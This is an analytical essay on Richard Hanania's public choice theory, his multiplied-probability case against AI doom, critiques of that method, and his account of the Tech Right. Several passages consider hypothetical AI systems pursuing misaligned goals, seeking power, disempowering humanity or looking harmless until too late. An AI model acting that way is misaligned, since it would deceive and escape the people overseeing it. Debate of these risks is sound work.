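# Richard Hanania's techno-optimism, the Tech Right and his views on AI risk

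## Hanania's work and his use of public choice theory

Richard Hanania (born 1985) is an American political scientist and writer on the right. His attacks on diversity programmes influenced Republican policy, and he has since become a critic of Donald Trump's movement. He earned a law degree from the University of Chicago in 2013 and a doctorate in political science from UCLA in 2018. In 2020 he founded a think tank, the Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology (CSPI), and he writes a widely read newsletter on Substack. His first book, *Public Choice Theory and the Illusion of Grand Strategy* (2021), is an academic study of American foreign policy. In *The Origins of Woke* (2023) he traces "wokeness" to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and to later court decisions and executive orders. In *Kakistocracy* (2026) he argues against populism.

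In *You don't have to hand it to Richard Hanania*, Mathias (2026) recounts his 2023 HuffPost investigation, which showed that Hanania had written for white supremacist sites in his twenties under the name "Richard Hoste". Writing as Hoste, Hanania called for the forced sterilisation of people with low IQs, among other things. Within days of the investigation, in *My Journey Out of Extremism*, Hanania (2023) called his old beliefs "repulsive" and described himself as a convert to classical liberalism. Several columnists doubted the conversion at the time, and Mathias still does. He cites racist remarks that Hanania made under his own name in 2023 and Hanania's later writing on "Elite Human Capital", which Mathias reads as the old ranking of human beings in politer words.

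Hanania also writes about artificial intelligence, and he is sceptical of AI doom, the view that advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity. The usual argument for that view is based on misalignment, which means that an AI system's goals differ from what its makers or users want. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system, but it could be fatal in one far more capable than people, because the system might pursue the wrong goal and nobody would be able to stop it. In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, Hanania rejects the claim that AI has a good chance of killing everyone "because it will have a utility function that is misaligned with human values". (A utility function scores outcomes, and a system that has one acts to bring about the outcomes with the highest scores.) He calls the people who believe this claim "doomers". His doubts about them could rest on his views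 of machines, history or politics, and the starting point for his views of politics is public choice theory, which appears in the title of his first book.

### Public choice theory, step by step

Public choice theory explains politics by assuming that officials, voters and lobbies respond to their own incentives. Economists developed it to explain domestic policy, particularly why democracies keep policies that leave most citizens worse off.

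Suppose a programme costs each of 300 million taxpayers one dollar a year and pays the whole $300 million to a single contractor. The contractor can sensibly spend millions on lobbyists to keep it, while a taxpayer who gave up an afternoon to fight it would lose more than the dollar he might save. Economists call the contractor's interest concentrated and the taxpayers' interest diffuse. The programme can therefore survive for decades even if the public gets nothing from it. All the taxpayers would gain if they all fought it, but each does better to leave the fight to others. Economists call this a collective action problem.

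Voters could in principle punish the politicians responsible, but only if they knew about the programme, and learning about it takes time. A voter's expected benefit from studying an issue is roughly the chance that one vote decides the election multiplied by what the better policy is worth to that voter. If the chance is one in ten million and the better policy is worth $10,000, the expected benefit is a tenth of a cent. Staying uninformed is then a reasonable choice, known as rational ignorance.

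Officials also have their own aims. A president wants to win the next election, agency officials want funding, and a general may want a second career. In *One Grand Disillusion*, a review of the 2021 book, Lankov (2022) quotes Hanania's remark that American leaders are people "selected for their skill at winning elections and staying in power", which is a different skill from planning twenty years ahead.

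### The 2021 book on foreign policy

Hanania thinks the "unitary actor model" is badly wrong. Scholars of international relations who use it treat a state as though it were one rational person with goals, a ranking of options and a long-range plan, or "grand strategy". When the book was released, Hanania wrote that no scholar believes this literally, but that the field regards it as close enough.

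The fullest summary of his argument is Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), an admiring contest entry by an anonymous reader (the blog's host later warned that at least one paragraph looked plagiarised). It lists three defences of the model and Hanania's answers. Hans Morgenthau held that states crave power because human beings do. Hanania replies that this doesn't explain how millions of power-seekers come to act together. John Mearsheimer and others held that nationalism binds a country into one actor. Hanania replies that armies have to pay their soldiers and governments need tariffs to protect domestic industry, so national feeling is evidently weaker than financial self-interest. Kenneth Waltz held that rivals conquer states that fail to act strategically, so only strategic states survive. Hanania answers that there have never been enough states for such selection to work, and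 that conquest has nearly vanished.

Hanania replaces the single actor with three concentrated interests: government contractors, especially weapons manufacturers; the national security bureaucracy; and foreign governments that want American money or protection. They fund think tanks, feed stories to journalists who depend on them for access, and offer jobs. About 80 per cent of the three- and four-star generals who retired between 2004 and 2008 became defence industry consultants or executives. Hanania says everybody would laugh at "postal experts" who always wanted more spent on the mail if the post office and its contractors funded them.

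Hanania thinks foreign policy is especially open to this because the public knows so little about it and officials can classify what they prefer to keep quiet. Lankov highlights a 2015 poll that Hanania uses, in which a third of Republican supporters favoured bombing Agrabah, the fictional city in Disney's *Aladdin*, and 44 per cent of Democrats would have welcomed its refugees.

Hanania's account of the 2003 invasion of Iraq illustrates his method. A government with a strategy would have decided what would replace Saddam Hussein before removing him. By Hanania's account, the Bush administration planned to hand power to Iraqis quickly but dropped the plan after one conversation. On 8 May, less than two months after the invasion, Paul Bremer, who was to run the occupation, met George W. Bush alone and argued against an early transfer of power. Bush agreed, and immediately afterwards told his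 cabinet that their meeting might not be necessary. Zalmay Khalilzad, who was working on the new Iraqi government, could not remember any meeting about disbanding the Iraqi army, which put some 400,000 soldiers out of work. Hanania's explanation is that Bush was angry and sensed that a wider war was good politics, that his advisers already had a target in mind, and that none of them would have to live with the results.

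That is strong evidence against a grand strategy. It is weaker evidence for the influence of the three interests, because anger, electoral instinct and carelessness explain most of what happened, and the arms makers had little part in it. A government can lack a strategy without interest groups controlling its policy. Troop deployments fit the theory better. Excluding Afghanistan, the countries with the most American soldiers in 2019 were Japan, Germany, South Korea and Italy, much as in the 1950s, although the Soviet Union had since collapsed and China had risen. Host governments save on their own defence, and the American armed services keep bases they are used to. Even here, Hanania considers inertia the dominant force and says the interested parties justify it afterwards.

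Reviewers mostly liked the book. The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch complained only about the price. Lankov raised a real difficulty, which is that Hanania argues states cannot plan, yet describes foreign governments as steering Washington cleverly. Hanania answers that dictatorships and countries under serious threat do behave like single actors. Lankov was not persuaded, and saw in this a familiar patriotic picture of a naive America among crafty foreigners. He also called the proposed reforms half-measures. They include limits on retired officers working for Pentagon contractors and a requirement that think tanks disclose their funders. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanania himself has conceded that they are more or less impossible to pass. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, whose author works for Boeing, objected that Hanania leaves out advocacy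 groups, which can organise the diffuse public that the theory discounts. This objection matters beyond foreign policy. If campaigners can sometimes beat concentrated interests, capture is a tendency whose strength has to be judged case by case.

### Voters and shoppers

Hanania returned to incentives in a more popular form in April 2026, with *Two Ways to Think About the Collective Will*. He argues that people express what they want through their political opinions and through their everyday choices. Shoppers have a reason to think because they bear the consequences of their own mistakes. Voters almost never have that reason, since one vote changes nothing, and so they "indulge in whatever positions happen to sound good". This argument goes further than rational ignorance, because an ignorant voter might err in any direction, while the voter Hanania describes errs towards whatever is pleasant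 to believe.

Hanania's best illustration is a test that a businessman ran during Trump's 145 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Some visitors to his website saw a Chinese-made shower head at $129, and others saw an American-made one at $239. He sold 584 of the first and none of the second, although most Americans say that buying domestic products matters to them. One product on one website is not enough evidence for a theory of democracy, but the test shows a clear gap between what people say they value and what they pay for.

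Hanania accepts laws that solve collective action problems, so he does not conclude that markets should decide everything. He gives the example of pollution, where each person would most like to be the only one allowed to pollute, so penalties leave most people better off. He distinguishes these laws from ones that force a moral or aesthetic vision on society. He thinks economic nationalism nearly always belongs to this second kind, though its supporters present it as solving a collective action problem.

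One passage in the essay is in tension with the 2021 book. Hanania writes that liberals do well in areas "the political discourse is not paying attention" to, where well-placed people can push through sensible policies, and he cites recent reforms at the Food and Drug Administration as an example. In the book, public inattention is what lets the arms makers win. Both can be true, but then we can infer little about whether policy will be good from low public attention alone, because the result depends on who the well-placed people are and what they want.

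### What the theory implies for AI policy

Hanania does not apply public choice theory to AI in either essay. The April 2026 piece mentions AI only at the end, where he hopes it will improve political debate. *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction* comes closer. In it, he estimates a 40 per cent chance, a figure he admits to inventing, that politics would block a solution to the AI problem even if one existed. He also objects to "lobbying for government control over the industry", but his reason is that it would delay a useful technology, and he does not mention captured agencies or self-interested officials. Any public choice argument about AI regulation attributed to him is therefore an inference from his other work.

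The public choice argument can also only apply to regulation. The theory concerns people in politics and has no bearing on whether a machine's goals will match its makers', so someone could accept all of Hanania's 2021 book and still think AI doom likely.

Other writers have made the argument he leaves out. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* draws partly on the Virginia school of economics, where public choice theory developed, and concludes that government cannot regulate AI effectively because regulators lack both the knowledge and the incentives. The R Street Institute warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules to its own advantage, and expects it to happen through an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists". The phrase refers to American laws against Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported out of conviction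 and bootleggers supported because the laws removed their competition. On this account, sincere people who fear AI supply the moral case for regulation, and large companies supply the details of the rules. The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* finds the same alliance in the AI debate. Noah (2026), writing from the left, shares the worry in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, arguing that AI does need regulating but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design the regulation.

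Someone who accepts Hanania's premises therefore has a reason to distrust an AI regulator. They have as much reason to distrust the companies when they lobby for no regulator, because the absence of a rule can be worth as much to a firm as a favourable rule. Hanania's own book contains an example from US policy toward China, a pattern he calls "build, then balance". American businesses organised to keep trade with China open, and Washington let them and at times helped, until China had grown strong enough for the military and its contractors to take over the policy. In the first phase, businesses were the concentrated interest, and they won by keeping restrictions off.

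Spending on AI politics follows a similar pattern. According to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), technology leaders are putting tens of millions of dollars into super PACs, which can spend without limit on American elections, while employee-led groups that want stronger oversight have far smaller budgets. A company's gain from releasing a powerful system is large and immediate, while the gain from avoiding a catastrophe is spread across everyone alive and future generations, who cannot vote or lobby. Public choice theory therefore gives at least as much reason to expect too little protection against such a danger as too much.

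Hanania trusts shoppers because they bear the consequences of what they buy. A subscriber to an AI service, however, gets all of the help but bears only a tiny share of any risk the technology poses to everyone else. If that risk is real, it resembles pollution, where Hanania accepts that the law should intervene. He would presumably answer that pollution is a proven harm and AI catastrophe a speculative one, in which case the dispute is about the probability of catastrophe rather than politics.

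The other exception is in the 2021 book, where, as Lankov reports, Hanania grants that democracies can plan coherently when they face an existential crisis such as a major war. A government convinced that AI threatened its survival might then regulate better than his theory would normally predict. But while an invading army is visible to everyone, many people who fear misalignment expect a dangerous AI system to look harmless until it is too late to act.

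## Belief in progress and his probability argument against AI doom

Hanania bases his estimate of how likely AI doom is on an argument in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, published by June 2025, and not on public choice theory, which can't provide one. He writes that he always found the doomers' case "somewhat compelling" but felt it was wrong, and that he finally worked out why. He argues that sceptics need to be right about only one argument, whichever it is, "and the whole thing falls apart".

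Suppose there are ten arguments against doom, each with a 20 per cent chance of being true and an 80 per cent chance of being false. The chance that all ten are false is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. The chance that the doomers are wrong is therefore about 89 per cent, even though a critic who examined each argument separately would find it weak.

Hanania reasons the same way about UFOs. To believe that aliens have visited Earth, a person has to believe that very intelligent aliens exist, that they want to come, that physics allows the trip and that they consider it worth the effort. The person also has to believe that aliens capable of interstellar travel are repeatedly photographed, but only in grainy images. A story that depends on so many things being true is probably false, even if nobody can say which of them is wrong. He thinks this applies to AI doom, and that the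 burden of proof is therefore on the people who predict it.

### The eight arguments

Hanania lists eight views that he says don't sound crazy to him, with probabilities he "just made up":

1. Returns to intelligence diminish steeply, so a machine much smarter than people would have no great advantage over them (25 per cent).
2. Alignment, the task of giving an AI system the goals its makers want, turns out to be fairly trivial. A chatbot told to use common sense will not respond to "make me a ham sandwich" by turning the user into one (30 per cent).
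3. An AI seeks power only if somebody programs it to. Hanania quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's joke that one highly advanced intelligence did evolve without the urge to conquer, namely women (25 per cent).
4. AI will simply be benevolent, because reason and morality are closely connected (10 per cent).
5. A superintelligent AI will find it useful to negotiate with people and keep them around, as people might trade with ants if the two could talk. He credits this argument to Katja Grace, who researches AI risk (10 per cent).
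6. Several superintelligent AIs will check and balance one another (10 per cent).
7. AI research will stagnate indefinitely, perhaps because it runs out of training data (35 per cent).
8. "Intelligence" is not one thing. There are only separate abilities, and the psychologists' *g*, a general factor inferred from the way scores on different mental tests rise and fall together, has misled people into imagining a single scale (35 per cent).

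Multiplying the chances that each is false (0.75 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.65) gives 12 per cent, which is Hanania's probability of doom. He then allows a 40 per cent chance that nothing could prevent it and a 40 per cent chance that politics would block any solution. That leaves about a 4 per cent chance (0.12 × 0.6 × 0.6) of a doom that people could avert.

Hanania thinks a 4 per cent chance of doom is high enough that people should work on the problem, and he is glad that some do. He disagrees with people who think doom is more likely than not, or who think it follows obviously from a few maxims such as "intelligent beings seek control over resources". He applauds doomers who take programming jobs and look for technical fixes, but objects when they lobby for government control.

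Hanania's step from 12 to 4 per cent does not reduce the risk of extinction. Humanity still dies in the other 8 per cent of cases, which he sets aside as beyond help. One of his two reasons for setting them aside is that politics may block a solution that exists. If the chance of that is 40 per cent, political persuasion is one of the more useful things a worried person could do, yet he discourages it.

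### What happens when the assumptions change

Multiplying the eight numbers is correct only if the arguments are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the others fail. Hanania partly concedes that they aren't. He asks whether the claim about power-seeking is just part of the claim that alignment is easy, and he calls the first and last items on his list "conceptually pretty close". Dropping diminishing returns and power-seeking to avoid double-counting raises the probability of doom from 12 to 22 per cent. If all eight arguments overlapped completely, so that the weaker ones could be true only when the strongest was, it would be 65 per cent.

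He answers that there are more ways to split arguments than to merge them, so a fuller list would favour him. But the effect of splitting is a reason to distrust the method. Suppose he had replaced "alignment is easy", at 30 per cent, with three separate techniques, each with a 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works would be 49 per cent, and doom would fall from 12 to 9 per cent, though no one had learned anything about alignment.

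Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, calls this kind of mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who had reached a low estimate by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages, explains the fallacy's components, one of which is failing to update far enough after each stage. The usual example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of the Republican nomination by multiplying Trump's odds of clearing six hurdles. A candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his odds at the fourth should be better. Likewise, if greater intelligence turns out to bring an enormous advantage, the idea that general intelligence is an illusion should no longer get a 35 per cent probability.

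The calculation also works only if each argument, when true, is enough by itself to prevent doom. Permanent stagnation would be enough if it came before AI became dangerous, and easy alignment would be enough if developers bothered with it. Natural benevolence would also be enough. An AI that never sought power unless programmed to would be fairly safe as long as nobody programmed it to. Most people who fear AI would reject that premise, though, because power is useful for almost any goal.

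The other four are weaker. Hanania himself hedges the one about rival AIs, writing that their competition "can create dangers for humanity" as well as opportunities. If a superintelligence kept people around like useful ants, they might survive but would have lost control of their future, which is also a form of doom. Even if abilities are separate, a machine could be superhuman at the ones that matter, such as hacking or designing viruses. Diminishing returns to cleverness would not cancel software's other advantages. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, lists several of these, including speed, and argues that many of them would each be enough for AI to quickly outperform people.

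The table shows Hanania's two results under different assumptions. Every row except the fourth keeps his own probabilities.

| Assumption | Doom | Doom that people could avert |
|---|---|---|
| All eight arguments count and are independent | 12% | 4% |
| The first and third drop out as duplicates | 22% | 8% |
| Only stagnation, easy alignment, benevolence and no unprogrammed power-seeking count | 31% | 11% |
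| All eight count, at half his probabilities | 38% | 14% |
| All eight overlap completely | 65% | 23% |

Given Hanania's inputs, 12 per cent is the upper limit on the probability of doom, because doom would be possible but not certain if all eight arguments failed. He also expects that there are good arguments against doom that he hasn't thought of, which would lower the estimate further.

### Running the argument backwards

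A commenter on Hanania's essay compared the method to Zeno's paradox and pointed out that it could equally be used to argue for doom. With Hanania's opening numbers, ten independent ways for AI to kill everyone, each with a 20 per cent chance, would give an 89 per cent chance of doom.

People who fear AI do argue like this. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (posted as So8res, 2022), Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, complained of being misread as thinking that ruin was a small target. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Soares thinks most possible outcomes are ruinous and that safety is the narrow path between them, and he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 per cent.

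I don't think the length of either list settles the question. Doom requires at least one route that no obstacle blocks, so the answer depends on how many routes each obstacle closes. If AI permanently stalls below human level, that closes every route that requires a superhuman machine, however many there are. If rival AIs restrain each other, that closes the route where a single system takes over, but not the one where several push people aside together.

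Sempere (2023) gives Hanania some support here in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*. He is unsure that doom has as many routes as its proponents say. When breaking the problem into steps gives a low probability, they tend to conclude that the method is biased, and he is uneasy that they seldom consider whether doom really does need several things to go wrong. A catastrophe caused by AI and the human extinction that might follow seem to him like two separate steps.

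The part of Hanania's argument that survives is a useful check on extreme confidence. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 90 per cent can give any single argument that would rule it out at most a 10 per cent chance of being right, whether or not the arguments overlap. With eight independent arguments of this kind, the average chance could be only about 1.3 per cent. Soares might accept that, but it is a demanding position on questions where, as Hanania says, smart people disagree about nearly everything. The argument has very little force against someone who puts doom at 30 per cent, since modest changes to Hanania's own inputs produce that figure.

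### Stagnation and easy alignment

Stagnation is one of the two most probable items on his list, but the trend has been in the opposite direction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the length of tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for roughly six years. Task length was measured by how long a skilled person would need.

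These are largely software tasks, and a halt could still come later. But a commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk*, an essay about how such estimates should change over time, points out that someone who expects to be saved by stagnation, and expects doom without it, should worry more with each year that AI does not stagnate. Removing stagnation from Hanania's calculation raises the 12 per cent estimate to 19 per cent and the 4 per cent estimate to 7 per cent.

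Hanania's argument that alignment is easy has a different weakness. In his ham sandwich example, he assumes the danger is that a machine will misunderstand what people mean. Chatbots now understand ordinary requests well, which removes one old worry. But people who fear misalignment mostly worry about a machine that understands them and pursues some other goal, and telling it to use common sense would not change that goal.

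A reader persuaded by that objection might cut Hanania's 30 per cent to 10. With stagnation already removed from the calculation, the probability of doom would then be 24 per cent, and the probability of doom that could be averted would be 9 per cent.

### Pinker, Shapira and motivated reasoning

In March 2023 Hanania published an email exchange with Pinker as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. He wrote in the introduction that his conversations with Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson had shifted his views "quite a bit". The doubt about *g* on his list also appears in the exchange, where he suggested that arguments over IQ had primed people to see intelligence as a single scale that includes animals and machines.

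Pinker may have contributed more to the overall shape of the argument. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted a paragraph of the exchange in *Steven Pinker on existential risk*. In it, Pinker complains that people worried about AI pile up "one dubious assumption after another" until their reasoning no longer rests on experience, and that each added assumption multiplies our ignorance. Hanania says he had never seen his own argument "put this way before". That may be true of the arithmetic, but the idea is close to Pinker's.

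He also explains that he happened to know two of the smartest "anti-doomers" alive before he looked into the question. This is an ordinary but one-sided way to learn about a subject, and the one-sidedness matters more than usual when the next step is to make up probabilities.

Liron Shapira later challenged the list in *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira* (Shapira, 2025), a debate of nearly two hours on his podcast, Doom Debates. Shapira belongs to PauseAI, a volunteer group that wants AI development paused. He likes to ask guests where they get off the "doom train", meaning which step towards doom they reject. The episode's chapters cover seven of the eight arguments in turn, at roughly four to nine minutes each. Stagnation has no chapter, though the longest one, at 22 minutes, is on progress in AI capabilities.

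The train image fits Hanania's position poorly, because he thinks there is some chance of getting off at each of eight stops rather than choosing one. He expects each to look unconvincing when someone examines it alone. Shapira's approach can still work against him. Halving every probability on the list triples his estimate of doom, so a critic can weaken his case significantly by weakening every argument a little, without refuting any.

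Hanania writes that his scepticism "could be motivated reasoning," because he hates the thought of giving up the subjects he enjoys for a narrow technical problem. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but it does mean that he started with the conclusion and came up with the numbers afterwards, based only on his own judgement. The motive he admits to is personal and has nothing to do with markets or regulation.

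### Progress and the cost of delay

Hanania discusses techno-optimism, the belief that new technology has nearly always left people better off, only after he has calculated the probability of doom. He writes that "if AI doesn't destroy us", it will be a massive boon, because it is hard to think of many technologies that people used voluntarily and that did not improve the world in the long run. He applies the record of past technology to the cases where humanity survives. None of the eight arguments relies on that record, so someone who fully shared his faith in progress could put the probability of doom at 4 per cent or at 60.

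Whether the record of past inventions suggests that AI is safe depends on what AI is compared with. Hundreds of inventions have come and gone without killing everybody, and AI looks safe beside electricity and the steam engine. It looks much less safe beside the arrival of a more intelligent species among less intelligent ones, which has gone badly for many animals since humans appeared. Voluntary use also doesn't protect bystanders. Motorists freely chose leaded petrol, and it poisoned people who had never owned a car. However, a few such cases don't overturn a claim about "many" technologies in "the long run".

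Hanania's belief in progress does support his case against regulation. If AI would bring enormous benefits, then doomers who frighten politicians and business leaders could, he warns, "delay a better future indefinitely". He mentions nuclear power in passing as a precedent. The familiar argument is that public fear held back a source of clean energy, so people kept burning coal, which did more harm than the reactors would have done. He adds that slower progress is also dangerous, because a humanity that stays "stupid" may eventually succumb to a superbug or a nuclear war.

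The nuclear case is good evidence that societies can overreact to a technology for decades, but it is poor evidence about how to treat a risk of extinction, because societies can recover from mistakes about nuclear power. Nearly everyone would survive even the worst reactor accident and could change policy afterward, and a country that rejected nuclear power in 1980 can still build it now.

On a rough comparison using his own figures, regulation that removed the whole 4 per cent chance of avertable doom would be worth up to 4 per cent of everything humanity stands to gain in the future. A ten-year delay would lose far less than that if the future is long. Hanania could reply that regulation would remove only a sliver of the risk, or that the delay would never end, which is why his argument relies so heavily on the word "indefinitely". The superbug and the nuclear war could also change the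 result. But although he made up ten probabilities for the danger of AI and the chance of averting it, he gives none for either of these threats and doesn't estimate how far AI would reduce them.

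## What he meant by the Tech Right, and where AI risk stood in it

Many technology founders and investors share Hanania's faith in progress. He seems to have coined the term "Tech Right" for the right-leaning ones in his 2023 newsletter post *Understanding the Tech Right*, according to RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025). In the post, he points to Elon Musk, who had recently bought Twitter, and to the investors Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and Joe Lonsdale, among others. He was open about wanting to help them, and wrote that naming a movement is a way to give it power.

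Hanania's definition starts from a simple picture of American politics, in which conservatives accept hierarchy and resist change, while liberals do the opposite. The Tech Right accepts inequality and welcomes change. That combination suits capitalism, because competition makes some people much richer than others and keeps destroying old ways of doing things. Members of the Tech Right therefore tend to favour free markets.

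They also believe that biology strongly influences how individuals and groups fare. Hanania calls this following the science, but the evidence is much stronger for individuals than for groups. A trait can be highly heritable within each of two groups even if the gap between them comes entirely from their environments. This part of the definition is the closest to the ranking of human beings that Mathias finds in Hanania's later work.

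The last element is Hanania's view of history. He writes that every good thing we have once faced plausible objections based on equality or tradition, so "what are the odds the naysayers are right this time?" He thinks falling birth rates are the best evidence against progress, but he expects technology to help there too, through IVF and perhaps drugs that delay menopause.

### Libertarians, conservatives and TESCREAL

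Hanania concedes that most of this is libertarianism. One difference is that the Tech Right supports public spending on science, because markets may produce too little basic research when everyone can use the results. He admits that self-interest may also play a part, and mentions the campaign to rescue depositors at Silicon Valley Bank. The other difference is that the Tech Right wants tough enforcement against crime, while libertarian organisations have funded the movement for softer sentencing.

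Hanania also disagrees with mainstream conservatives about immigration, trade and biotechnology. He compares limits on immigration and trade to affirmative action, since he thinks both sacrifice productivity to favour a chosen group. He would deal with any problems immigration causes as they arise, as engineers do. He also describes arguing with a friend in biotechnology who was sure that liberals would ban his work in the name of equity. Hanania pointed out that conservatives were the ones obstructing stem cell research and defending limits on gene editing, but the friend had picked his side and wouldn't change his mind.

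Hanania expected the alliance to last anyway, because both partners hated "wokeness" more than they disliked each other. Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, argues that social conservatives fared worse in it and that Big Tech now steers Trump's coalition. Hanania was disappointed for a different reason. He had hoped the newcomers would make conservatives smarter, but by October 2024 he was having doubts (Hanania, 2024, *The Catturd to Silicon Valley Billionaire Pipeline Must Be Broken*).

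"Tech Right" was also a friendlier replacement for a label that critics had already attached to much the same people. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, had coined "TESCREAL", and the philosopher Émile Torres was warning that it described a rising ideology. The letters stand for seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which wants to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology
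- extropianism, an early and very optimistic form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, which expects machine intelligence to transform the world suddenly
- cosmism, which looks forward to humanity spreading through space
- rationalism, here meaning an online community, founded largely by Yudkowsky, that tries to reason better
- effective altruism, which looks for the ways of doing good that achieve the most
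- longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future

Hanania mocks Gebru and Torres but says they are "generally correct" that something interesting was happening, and that the ideology they describe is "not too far off from my worldview". This is odd coming from a sceptic about AI doom, because that ideology includes the views of rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists, who have done more than anyone else to spread the fear of it.

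### Founders and paperwork

Hanania begins with universities to explain why technology, and not oil or banking, produced such a movement. As an academic he resented diversity requirements, but he resented institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, more. They took hours of his time whenever he wanted to run a survey that a newspaper could have run without asking anyone. Then universities became the most cautious institutions in the country during covid. He attributed all three to the kind of people universities attract, anxious conformists who want the status of a professor and don't mind the paperwork.

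He sees a start-up as the opposite of a university, because a founder may have nobody to answer to. Software has also had far more freedom than industries that move physical objects. His standard example of what regulators can do to an industry is nuclear power. So for decades, software was the easiest way for a talented, independent-minded young man with few connections to make his fortune.

At first these founders mostly kept out of politics. Hanania thinks three things changed that: how journalists and academics came to write about race and sex, the disorder on the streets of San Francisco, and covid. Silicon Valley worried about the virus while much of the liberal establishment was calling the worry racist. He also thinks California kept its restrictions far too long after vaccines arrived.

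This explanation draws surprisingly little on public choice theory. A public choice theorist would ask what a university administrator stands to lose by waiving a review, and federal research money is an obvious answer. Hanania says that the law arguably requires the boards but that universities could probably ignore it safely, then turns to the character of professors. His evidence is mostly his own experience in the social sciences.

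He also cites political donations. Tech employees give overwhelmingly to Democrats, while chief executives and company political committees divide their money more evenly. He reads this as proof that founders question dogma and the people who join later do not. But owners and employees also have different interests, and LPE Project's *Tech's Turn to Trump was a Labor Story* explains the turn to the right as part of an effort to suppress worker activism. *The group chats that changed America* (Smith, 2025) gives this some support. Smith reports that in private chats that began in 2020, executives rarely mentioned Trump but commiserated over employees who wanted them to declare that "Black Lives Matter". Hanania himself counts a chief executive's suppression of activism at his own company as a sign of the new movement. The donations fit either account, and both could be partly true.

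Other critics put more weight on hierarchy. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) describes Thiel, Musk and Andreessen as believing that their superior judgement lets them see through conventional thought. Jacobin's *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Farther and Farther Right* (2026) accuses the movement's well-funded intellectuals of doing the dirty work of open reactionaries. Hanania would dispute the tone, but accepting inequality is half of his own definition of the Tech Right.

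### The Tech Right and fear of AI

Hanania briefly mentions AI risk twice in the 2023 essay. Just after asking how likely the naysayers are to be right, he says that some of the Tech Right usually consider other supposed threats to civilisation, such as climate change and misinformation, overblown, but think AI doomers "have a good argument". He treats AI as a possible exception to the rule that alarms about progress are false.

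Hanania makes the other remark in reply to Torres. By his account, Torres thinks it is racist to worry about human extinction instead of racism, because a world that avoids extinction will still be unequal. Hanania answers that there is "nothing inherently right wing about worrying about existential risk", meaning the risk of extinction or of a collapse that humanity never recovers from.

So in 2023 these critics regarded the fear of extinction as right-wing, and Hanania was defending people whose conclusion he doubted. Some critics still see it that way. Wallens (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that warnings of a rogue AI apocalypse from technology executives and former employees hide reactionary aims. If right-wing technology politics can explain both fear of AI and dismissal of that fear, it is a poor explanation of either.

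Musk is even stronger evidence that a person could belong to the Tech Right and be afraid of AI. He is Hanania's first example of the movement, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months.

This rules out the idea that anyone with Hanania's politics would be a sceptic, but his politics may still have influenced his own scepticism. Two habits of thought in the essay could have contributed. He presumes that people who object to progress are wrong, and he advises waiting for problems with immigration and then fixing them, an approach that would make worry about AI look premature. He applies neither to AI doom, and the advice to wait would be a bad argument there, because people who expect doom think nobody will be left to fix anything.

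However, Hanania admires Silicon Valley for trusting its own reasoning about covid, then an unfamiliar danger, while respectable people called its concern alarmist. Someone with the same temperament could easily become an AI doomer.

Steven Pinker is a likelier common source of Hanania's optimism and his doubts about AI doom. Hanania writes that the Tech Right broadly shares Pinker's view that life has been getting better, and he says Pinker, along with Robin Hanson, shifted his thinking on AI. Pinker's influence could explain why Hanania holds both ideas even if neither implies the other.

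### Hanania, Andreessen and effective accelerationism

The politics of the Tech Right has clearer consequences for regulation. People who believe software flourished because governments mostly left it alone will want governments to leave AI alone too. Comparing Hanania with two louder opponents of the doomers helps to separate that belief from any estimate of how dangerous AI is.

Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published the nearly 7,000-word essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that Andreessen wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Andreessen argues that fear of a murderous AI is a category error, because software isn't alive and so doesn't want anything. If that were right, the chance of doom from misalignment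 would be close to zero. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it still finds the moves that beat its opponent. The risk depends on whether a system reliably acts to bring something about, and Andreessen's argument doesn't show that AI systems won't.

Andreessen also makes the "bootleggers and Baptists" argument, which is missing from Hanania's writing on AI, and casts the chief executives of large AI companies as the bootleggers. He invests in AI start-ups, so he has something to gain from having no rules. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, he went further and said that deaths AI could have prevented, had it not been delayed, are a form of murder.

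Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, and above all AI, developed as fast as possible. It began as something close to an internet joke. An anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, to some bafflement, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, identifies him as Guillaume Verdon, a theoretical physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded a computing start-up, Extropic. Verdon meant e/acc to counter doomers and people who want less economic growth.

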